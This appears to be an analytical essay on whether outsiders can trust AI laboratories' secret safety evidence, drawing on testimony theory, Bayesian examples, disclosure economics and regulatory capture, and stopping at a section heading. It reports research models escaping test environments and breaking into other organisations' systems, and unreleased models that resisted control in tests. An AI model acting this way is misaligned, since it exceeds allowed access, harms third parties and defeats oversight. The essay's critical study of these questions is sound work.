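# Can Secret AI Research Justify Safety Claims That Outsiders Cannot Check?

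## What laboratories claim and what they keep secret

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call these companies laboratories and their strongest systems frontier models. A laboratory's staff work with a frontier model before customers do, and some models never go on sale. The staff therefore know things about the technology that governments, university scientists and rival firms do not. The companies make public statements about danger and safety based partly on this knowledge. Outsiders have to decide whether to believe such statements, act on them, or set them aside until somebody publishes the evidence.

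### What a laboratory learns first

Unreleased models are the largest part of what laboratories keep secret. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one that it called Model 2, which was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff already used it "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on a computer with little supervision), and that the company had no plans to release it. Three months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than anything they had released, and had found them difficult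 or impossible to control in internal tests.

A laboratory also sees its test results before anyone else and holds the logs of what its agents did. Other scientists cannot get access to most of this, as Holz argued in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science* of August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but added that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify it. "Discover" is a little too strong, because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and contained the intrusion into its own systems five days before OpenAI connected it to a test, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but needed OpenAI to link it to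 an evaluation.

Laboratories also keep research methods secret, including training recipes, data, and the internal measures they use to track progress. OpenAI's main measure for the early, most expensive stage of training is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text outside its training data (lower is better). In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of perplexity figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and conceded that they would help competitors. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because OpenAI takes the measurements on its own internal codebase.

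### What reaches the public

Laboratories normally report a model's tests and safeguards in a system card published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests of whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, automate AI research or misbehave dangerously. But in May 2025 Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results and that OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1. A year later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew stronger, and that the United States had no federal transparency requirement.

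A risk report is a periodic written argument about the overall risk from a laboratory's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the company's current safety policy, and Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which assesses one model, the report covers all of the company's models, including those used only internally. It also describes the safeguards and security around them and rates each of four categories of catastrophe.

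Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports. One line in the February report's table of contents reads only "Appendix redacted". In another report, Anthropic said it cut passages because publishing them would either raise the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive material without enough public benefit to justify it. The company's technical employees and some external reviewers can read the full text, and Anthropic asks those reviewers to comment on whether the cuts are appropriate.

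Laboratories also make claims through less formal channels. Executives write essays (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is known for long ones), post on social media, testify and give speeches, including some to the United Nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Some employees give reporters warnings anonymously, but no company takes responsibility for these, and readers cannot tell who is speaking or what that person saw.

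### Warnings and assurances

A safety claim is any public statement by a laboratory about how dangerous or safe AI systems are. A claim that a danger exists or is near is a warning, and a claim that a risk is low or adequately controlled is an assurance.

In his essay on perplexity, Pachocki warns that he expects "further transformative capabilities" once models predict text slightly better than they do now. He admits that he does not know what those capabilities will be, and asks developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Similar warnings go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, an episode recounted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's February risk report instead offers an assurance. It rates the risk as "very low" in three of its categories, though "not negligible"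 in two of those, and as low with substantial uncertainty for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company concludes from these ratings that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

The labels apply to statements, not companies. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of danger in its own safety framework, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as something of a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Two weeks later OpenAI made both kinds of claim about Astra. It said the model had reached the critical threshold in cybersecurity but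 could still be released broadly, because only trusted testers would at first get its strongest capabilities in that field.

Warnings and assurances serve different company interests. A warning can make a company look responsible and help it shape regulation. One financial analyst told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the big firms were using safety to shut out smaller competitors. An assurance lets a company keep training and selling its models. In September, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to list their shares, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both as courting Wall Street while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Anyone who dismisses warnings because they are good for business should discount assurances for the same reason.

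Warnings and assurances also call for different checks. If a laboratory warns that a model can already break into a certain kind of computer system, one well-documented demonstration is enough to confirm it. No single test can confirm an assurance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the test may have missed it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that outside testers sometimes find stronger capabilities than the companies' own tests did. When an assurance relies on safeguards, outsiders also need to know whether they are switched on. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said laboratories had many times not deployed safeguards on internal use.

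Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. No demonstration could confirm that estimate, and the judgement used to turn the secret evidence into a number may matter more than the evidence itself. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" claim is much easier to prove, because it requires only that the company's tests failed to exclude the danger.

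### The argument in five premises

Laboratories seldom spell out why outsiders should rely on evidence they cannot see. Laid out in full, the case runs like this:

1. The laboratory has observed evidence that outsiders lack.
2. That evidence supports the claim.
3. The laboratory reports it competently and honestly.
4. There is good reason not to publish it.
5. No better check is available in time.

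Therefore outsiders should act on the claim.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined the assurance in Anthropic's February report that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* confirmed that Anthropic had private evidence and had shared some of it with METR (premise 1), but METR did not think the evidence in the report was good enough (premise 2). Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers would be compatible with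 a chance of 1% or 49%.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. So the assurance was probably true, but Anthropic's published argument for it was inadequate. A reader who trusted the company would have reached the right belief on poor grounds, and it would be dangerous to trust claims about the next model in the same way.

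Competent and honest reporting (premise 3) can break down without anybody lying. Anthropic's February report listed real-time classifiers, filters that block help with weapons, among its protections. In August the company disclosed that its biological-weapon filters had been off for conversations with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of conversations at 133 million. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that the discovery led it to revise its previous rating for that category of risk. The February assurance was wrong on this point, though Anthropic presumably believed it at the time. Disclosing the error is some evidence of the company's honesty, but the evidence is limited. In *Anthropic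 Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi took the August document as moderately good news on the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which outsiders cannot check.

The need for secrecy (premise 4) combines two needs, which Anthropic distinguishes in its own reasons for redaction. A laboratory may withhold a recipe for a weapon to protect everyone, or a training method to protect itself commercially. It can set the commercial reason aside, as OpenAI did when it published its perplexity figures. Publication soon let outsiders question the graph, which they could not have done if it had stayed secret. Within about a week, thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* relayed doubts about whether the graph corrected for a change in how the models split text into units, and whether its striking shape was an artefact of measurement.

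Whether a better check exists in time (premise 5) depends on review and release schedules as much as on the science. METR began its official review on 6 March 2026 and delivered its final versions to Anthropic on 27 April, about seven weeks later. METR states that the review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. Careful outside checking is evidently possible, but the newer model already existed before the reviewers had finished their work on the earlier one.

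### Three things "act on the claim" could mean

The conclusion is vaguer than the premises because acting on a claim might mean believing it, taking a precaution in case it is true, or imposing binding rules on others because of it. These require different amounts of evidence.

The strength of a belief should match the evidence for it. A precaution can make sense even without belief. If it costs *C* and would avert a harm of size *L*, it is worth taking once the probability of that harm exceeds *C/L*, so a hospital or a power company might reasonably patch its systems on a warning that it thinks has a one-in-twenty chance of being right. A well-known weakness of this formula is that when *L* is large enough, such as the death of everyone, even a tiny probability seems to justify any expense. Binding rules need a stronger justification than voluntary precautions because they burden people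 who may not accept the claim and who can fairly expect to see the case for imposing the rules on them.

The same scale applies in reverse to safety assurances. Acting on an assurance means dropping a precaution or leaving a rule unwritten, and most of the people who bear the risk if it is wrong are not the ones who gave it.

American politicians blurred these differences in November 2026, after Mills published the fears of the unnamed employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from those employees directly, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year. An anonymous warning is enough to justify a hearing, which takes little effort and may make secret evidence public, but justifying a compulsory halt to training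 would require far more.

### No weight at all, or no time to wait

A strict critic would say that a claim nobody can test should carry no weight in policy, whatever the details of the argument. If a company would make the same claim whether or not it was true, and nobody could ever show it to be false, the claim gives its audience no evidence. A government that acts on such claims also lets whoever owns the secret decide part of its policy, and citizens and competitors cannot contest evidence they have never seen. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to Transformer in 2025 that the companies grade their own homework, and in April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* made the same complaint about OpenAI's decision to release that model.

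Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to "verify" or "disprove", so sending in an auditor would not help much. This supports the critic, but her conclusion is milder. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence, and she does not say that the existing claims count for nothing. That seems right, because an untested claim is worth very little if no observation could refute it, but a company already puts its reputation at stake when it makes a precise claim that an evaluator could check next month.

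The laboratories' best reply is that dangerous abilities appear without warning, so waiting for public proof may mean waiting for the harm. Pachocki says OpenAI had tried its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to arrive once it moved to a model with a slightly better perplexity score. Nobody had known in advance that the change would come at that point. He thinks a similar jump in AI research is conceivable as soon as 2027, and he warns that laboratories may not be testing for the abilities that come next. Hugging Face got its proof of what OpenAI's agents could do when they broke into its production systems.

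If harm can arrive before anyone has public proof of danger, there is a serious case for giving some weight to warnings that lack such proof, at least where the precaution is easy to take. The same argument does not support trusting a company's unverified assurance that its model is safe. Such an assurance is a reason to look harder before release, because the shortage of time that makes a warning urgent also makes it more hazardous to rely on unchecked claims of safety.

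## When an outsider can reasonably believe an unpublished finding

Premise 3 of the argument is that a laboratory reports its private evidence competently and honestly. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence must decide how far to trust the laboratory. Philosophers call this the problem of testimony: when may one person believe something because another person says it? In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argued that nobody could live by a rule of believing only what they had checked. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and he had evidence for neither. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

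Hardwig's alternative is as follows. Suppose A has good evidence for a claim and B does not, but B has good reasons to think that A does. Then B has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could never follow A's evidence. These reasons are odd because they concern A rather than the claim, and hearing about A does not strengthen the case for the claim. The case is also no stronger if C then trusts B. However long the chain grows, it has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

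Scientists depend on each other in this way too. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50. One group then spent about 60 more person-years analysing a third of the data. The team isolated 47 events of the kind it wanted from 300,000 interesting ones. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from.

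Believing a laboratory's unpublished findings takes more trust than believing this team's measurement, which other physicists could check for themselves. William Bugg, a member of the team, expected another group to have a considerably better measurement within three years. Scientists rarely repeat each other's experiments, but they do so when a result is important and looks suspicious. Hardwig relies on such checks when he discusses bias. He says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter less among peers, because biased peers "will be found out".

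If a laboratory keeps its data secret, its peers cannot check its claims. Even a professor of machine learning who understands the methods perfectly may have to take the findings on trust, as a layperson would. Hardwig's case for deferring to experts is therefore much weaker for secret AI research than for physics or medicine. The professor's problem is easier to fix than the layperson's, because the professor lacks only access to the data, which the laboratory can grant.

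### What outsiders can still judge

Hardwig later described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman replied that this trust need not be blind, and compared the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Outsiders can sometimes make a similar check on a laboratory, as METR did when it confirmed that Anthropic had private evidence behind its February risk report.

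Goldman considers a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five things the layperson could go by: the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records. When the data are secret, only one side has seen them, which affects some of these five much more than others.

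Secrecy weakens arguments more than it weakens other kinds of evidence. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson has no way to tell whether it is true, and secrecy makes a laboratory's key premises esoteric for everyone outside. He suggests that a layperson can instead watch a debate and infer that whoever can answer every objection probably knows more. That test unfairly favours the laboratory here, because critics cannot rebut data they have never seen, and the laboratory can always reply that they would agree if they had seen it. Outsiders can still criticise the reasoning the laboratory publishes. For example, anyone could have spotted the flaw in the employee survey behind Anthropic's February assurance on automated research.

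Agreement among experts adds weight only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. The same holds for a supporter who agrees with the guru only some of the time, as long as the supporter is equally likely to agree when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If expert X already believes a hypothesis H, then expert Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

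P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y can meet this condition by gathering separate evidence or by checking X's reasoning for flaws that X missed. Politicians and commentators who repeat a laboratory's claim have usually done neither. An employee who ran the tests, or argued with the people who did, is a better witness. A second laboratory that finds the same ability in its own model is better still, although Goldman warns that people in the same field often share influences.

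Outsiders can check a scientist's credentials even when the research is secret, because credentials are public. But a doctorate shows only that qualified people once judged the scientist competent, not that the scientist's unpublished experiment was sound or that the employer described it fairly.

Secrecy does not hide a company's interests either, and Goldman considers them among the easiest things for a layperson to discover. He cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because a company may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Even so, a reader who cannot examine the studies should give less weight to a favourable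 one if a company sponsored it.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can check parts of that record without already knowing the right answers, because a statement that is esoteric now can be easy to check later. Almost nobody in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. An expert who keeps getting such questions right must have some knowledge or method that other people lack.

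Laboratories can build a record in the same way. If a company announces that an unreleased model can find a certain kind of software flaw, outsiders can check the claim once the model is on sale. Anthropic's record should also include its February assurance about its weapon filters, which proved partly wrong. But some claims can't be checked in time. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, we will probably survive those years, so our survival would be little evidence against the estimate. A good warning can also look like a false alarm afterwards because people acted on it.

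*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman and doubts that laypeople can tell whom to believe by assessing the people who testify. That doubt seems right for a single dramatic announcement from a company with no track record, but it is less convincing for a company that regularly makes precise claims and lets others check them later.

### How far an announcement should move a belief

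Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the speaker's motives matter. Suppose an outsider starts with a probability of 0.2 that a certain dangerous capability exists. A laboratory would announce it with probability 0.9 if it is real and with probability 0.1 if it is not. Then

P(real | announced) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

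In 100 such hypothetical cases, the capability is real in 20, and the laboratory announces it in 18 of those. The laboratory also announces the capability in 8 of the 80 cases where it isn't real. So 18 of its 26 announcements are true.

Suppose that warnings attract investors and publicity, and that this raises the false-announcement rate from 0.1 to 0.6. The laboratory still makes 18 true announcements but now makes 48 false ones, so the outsider's probability that a warning is true is only 18/66, or 0.27. The laboratory detects real dangers as well as before, but its warnings are weaker evidence because it often issues them when there is no danger.

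A reviewer can restore much of the announcement's lost credibility. Suppose a reviewer examines the evidence for an announced claim and confirms it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not. The reviewer will confirm about 16 of the 18 true announcements and about 10 of the 48 false ones, so a confirmation raises the outsider's probability from 0.27 to 0.63. If the reviewer declines to confirm, the probability falls below 0.05. A reviewer who saw only what the laboratory chose to show might confirm 90% of the false announcements as well. That reviewer would be one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, and the outsider's probability would stay at 0.27. It therefore matters a great deal whether real reviewers are independent.

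Counting how many people make a claim can produce a large error. If, instead of a review, four employees read the same internal summary and repeated the announcement, a reader who treated all five statements as independent would arrive at a probability of 0.65. That is slightly higher than the reviewer's confirmation justified, even though the employees added no new evidence.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows a real laboratory's false-announcement rate. But outsiders can test a guess about it against a track record. At a rate of 0.6, only about 27 of every 100 comparable announcements would hold up, compared with about 69 at a rate of 0.1. If outsiders found that seven of a company's last ten warnings had proved true, they would have some reason to think 0.6 is too high.

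### When a precaution is worth its cost

The *C/L* rule determines whether these shifts change what an outsider should do, by comparing a precaution's cost, *C*, with the loss it would avert, *L*. Suppose *L* is 10 and, for now, that the loss will follow if the capability is real and nobody takes the precaution. A precaution costing 1 is then worth taking if the probability that the capability is real exceeds 0.1, and one costing 5 if it exceeds 0.5.

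| What the outsider has heard | Probability that the capability is real | Worth paying 1? | Worth paying 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| An announcement, with a false-announcement rate of 0.1 | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| An announcement, with a false-announcement rate of 0.6 | 0.27 | Yes | No |
| The same, and a reviewer confirms it | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, and the reviewer declines to confirm it | 0.04 | No | No |

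The commercially motivated announcement changes neither decision. The outsider's original probability of 0.2 already justified the cheap precaution, and the expensive one is still unjustified after the announcement. A hospital that patches its computers after such a warning is acting mostly on what it already had reason to believe.

The review can change either decision, so it is worth paying for. An outsider who skips the precaution that costs 5 faces an expected loss of 2.73. Waiting for the review, and taking that precaution only if the review confirms the finding, lowers the expected cost to 2.23, so the review is worth up to 0.5 if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. If something might, it makes sense to take the cheap precaution at once and decide about the expensive one when the reviewer reports.

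The rule also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, both thresholds double. The cheap precaution is then worth buying only if the probability of danger is above 0.2, which it barely is after the weak announcement. The expensive one is not worth buying even if the danger is certain.

A claimant could exploit the rule's known weakness by inflating *L*. If a laboratory says that the loss would be 10,000 instead of 10, the threshold for a precaution costing 5 drops from 0.5 to 0.0005. But the rule uses the probability of the loss, not just of the capability. A model may be able to find flaws in software without being able to shut down a country's power supply. Outsiders therefore have to judge how likely the larger loss is. If it is a thousand times less likely than the smaller one, the claimant gains nothing by inflating *L*. However, probabilities do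 not always fall that fast, and some enormous harms may be fairly likely.

A better reply is that an announcement the laboratory would have made anyway does not change the outsider's probability. If that probability still exceeds the tiny threshold, the precaution was already worth taking before the announcement, and the secret evidence adds nothing to the public reasons for it, which anyone can dispute.

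Opponents of a precaution can inflate *C* in the same way, for example by claiming that a pause in AI development would cause millions of deaths by delaying medicines. Whoever applies the rule should take both numbers from someone who isn't seeking a particular decision, and preferably fix them before hearing the secret claim. This works fairly well for a data breach or a power cut. It doesn't settle what number to put on human extinction, so the rule offers much less protection against a determined claimant in that case.

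### Why vague statements may be the most that outsiders can trust

The Bayesian example took the false-announcement rate as given. Economists have studied how a speaker's interests affect what listeners can learn, beginning with statements that are free to make and impossible to verify, which they call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model. A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision affecting both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

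Suppose that danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A government wants the level of precaution to equal the danger. A laboratory wants it to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals. If the government believed exact figures, a laboratory that observed 0.5 would report 0.6, and the government would soon learn to ignore its decimals. Two vague messages can survive:

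- "Low" means that the danger is below 0.3, and the government responds with a precaution of 0.15.
- "High" means that it is above 0.3, and the government responds with 0.65.

A laboratory that observes exactly 0.3 would like a precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from the government's responses to "low" and "high". A laboratory that observes less than 0.3 does better by saying "low", and one that observes more does better by saying "high", so neither has a reason to lie. If the gap between the precautions the laboratory and the government want narrows to 0.05, the laboratory can credibly send three different messages. If the gap widens to 0.25 or more, the government can learn nothing from what the laboratory says.

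Crawford and Sobel found that, under certain assumptions, communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while messages between parties with directly opposed interests convey no information. AI companies and the public fall between these extremes, since both want to avoid a catastrophe but only the company earns revenue from the model. Outsiders may therefore learn something from a company's statement that a risk is low or that its staff are worried. They should be more sceptical of fine distinctions, such as the one in Anthropic's report between a "very low" risk and a "very low" risk that is "not negligible", unless somebody can check how the company made the distinction.

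### When silence is bad news

When a company can prove what it says, outsiders can also learn from what it leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, buyers know that the seller knows, and anyone can count the apples after the sale. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers who understand this will disclose everything, including bad news.

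Paul Milgrom published the same result in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. If it applied to AI laboratories, a company with good safety results would publish them, everyone could read a missing result as a bad one, and no law would have to compel disclosure. But the result depends on demanding conditions. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that it needs antifraud laws strong enough to stop sellers from making false statements. Grossman also requires the statements to be specific enough to check. A diamond's weight qualifies, but a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers does not, and neither would a laboratory's claim to be the most careful in its industry.

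Publishing proof must also do the laboratory no harm. Suppose a laboratory knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and wants outsiders to believe the score is as high as possible. To prove the score, it would have to publish details that help its competitors, which it considers as bad as lowering outsiders' estimate by 20 points. In equilibrium, every laboratory below 40 stays silent, and outsiders correctly estimate that the silent ones average 20. A laboratory with a score of 70 publishes because it ends up with the equivalent of 50, compared with 20 if it stayed silent. Publishing would leave a laboratory with a score of 30 with only 10, so it stays silent. At exactly 40, publishing and silence are worth the same.

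Silence still suggests a below-average score in this example, where the average over all laboratories is 50, but it no longer implies the lowest score. Outsiders cannot tell a silent laboratory whose model scores 35 from one whose model scores 2. If the cost of proof rises to 50 points, nobody publishes and outsiders learn nothing from silence. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, credits Robert Verrecchia's 1983 work with the general result that the threshold for disclosure rises with a fixed cost of disclosing. Verrecchia later found that the threshold falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. A laboratory with a careful measurement therefore has less to gain from silence than one with only a rough impression, if the cost of publishing is the same.

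Outsiders must also know that the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would change their company's share price without harming its future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to disclose.

In the safety-score example, suppose that proof is free but only half of the laboratories have run the test. Those without a result have to stay silent, and their models average 50. Laboratories with scores below about 41 will hide among them, because outsiders will rate a silent laboratory at about 41. If 90% of the laboratories have run the test, and outsiders know this, the threshold drops to about 24. Dye reached a similar result in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* for investors, who may or may not know whether a firm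 has received information. The more likely they are to know, the lower the threshold below which the firm withholds it. So even a public list of the tests a company has run, without the results, would make its silences more informative.

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, outsiders could not tell whether the results were bad, whether they were unfinished, or whether publishing them had drawbacks. Outsiders had reason to become somewhat more worried, but not to conclude that the model had failed its tests.

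Grossman also considers qualities that nobody can easily verify. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can easily see when it breaks down, so a warranty can take the place of proof. Buyers should suspect a car sold without a full warranty. Likewise, a laboratory that could not publish the evidence behind an assurance could promise to pay for the damage if the assurance proved false. That promise would be believable for ordinary failures but would mean little for the worst ones, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no survivors to claim compensation.

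### Statements against the speaker's interest

People are generally more willing to believe a statement that would harm the speaker if others accepted it, and Bayes' rule explains why they are right to. Suppose a laboratory would lose customers by announcing the dangerous capability from the earlier example. It announces only half of the real cases, and only 2% of the cases in which there is nothing to report. An announcement from this laboratory raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.86, well above the 0.69 for the more forthcoming laboratory. The increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is high because few companies would invent a story that costs them money. The same laboratory's silence is weak evidence, lowering the probability only to 0.11, because the laboratory hides half of what it finds.

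The cheap-talk example shows the same pattern. The laboratory wanted more precaution than the government did, and its "low" message narrowed the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while its "high" message left a range 0.7 wide. A listener learns more when a speaker inclined towards alarm says that there is little to worry about. A company that wants to sell a model has the opposite bias, so its admissions of danger are more informative than its assurances of safety. Likewise, a campaigner who has built a following on distrust of the laboratories deserves more belief than usual when conceding that one of them got something right.

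This principle must be applied carefully because a speaker's interests can conflict. Anthropic's admission about its biological-weapon filters is easy to believe because it embarrassed the company. But a company may also admit a small fault to win trust for a larger claim, which the admission does little to support. A warning that would cost a company sales this year might bring it favourable regulation next year, so outsiders cannot assume that laboratories' warnings run against their interest. A speaker's sacrifice also does not show competence. An engineer who gives up a valuable job to warn the public about a model is very probably sincere, but may still have misread the test results.

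## Commercial motives and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026, ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Critics replied that this would lead to regulatory capture, with frightened governments writing rules that protected Anthropic from its competitors.

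### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and mainly benefit from it. A government can subsidize an industry, keep new firms out, hold back substitutes for its product or fix its prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that decided which airlines could operate in the United States. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that the board never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

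A rule that enriches somebody may also have sincere supporters. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because the legal shops had to close. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere, or wrong about alcohol. In AI, the same company can sincerely support a rule on safety grounds and also profit from it.

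Companies can also capture a regulator by controlling what it knows. An agency that can't see the evidence has to rely on the company to tell it what the danger is, how to measure it and what would reduce it. The company can then steer the agency without bribing anyone, by choosing what to show. Amodei conceded something close to this in his September essay. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights that sentence. This form of capture matters most for secret research, and it can happen even if everyone at the company is sincere.

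### The charge and the people who make it

Critics seldom set out the whole case, but it has four premises:

1. Warnings about a model's power advertise the model.
2. Safety rules impose fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones.
3. The rules may hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which undercut the laboratories' prices.
4. Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind the warnings.

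Therefore the warnings are a bid for protection, and governments should not act on them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, has made this charge for longer than most. On a podcast in May 2025, he accepted that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry but said companies were hyping such concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts political news. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later, a draft White House executive order repeated the charge, blaming state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). In August 2026 Sacks attacked plans for a body that would test models before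 release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, and predicting "pure regulatory capture".

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a Paris conference in June 2025 that AI developers should work in the open if they wanted people to believe their work was safe. That November, a senator expressed alarm at an Anthropic report on AI-assisted hacking. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to scare everyone so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

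Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, made a milder version of the charge in November 2026. He warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel" but thought many of their views on safety were "very genuinely held", according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware.

Conservative writers have made the cartel charge in more detail. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* compares Amodei's plan to American railway cartels, which lobbied for a rule requiring every railway to publish its rates. Published rates kept members from secretly undercutting each other. The comparison is good because inspectors who check that each laboratory keeps to an agreed pace would be as useful to a cartel as to a genuine safety agreement. Wanting inspectors is therefore poor evidence of either motive.

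### How far the commercial premises hold

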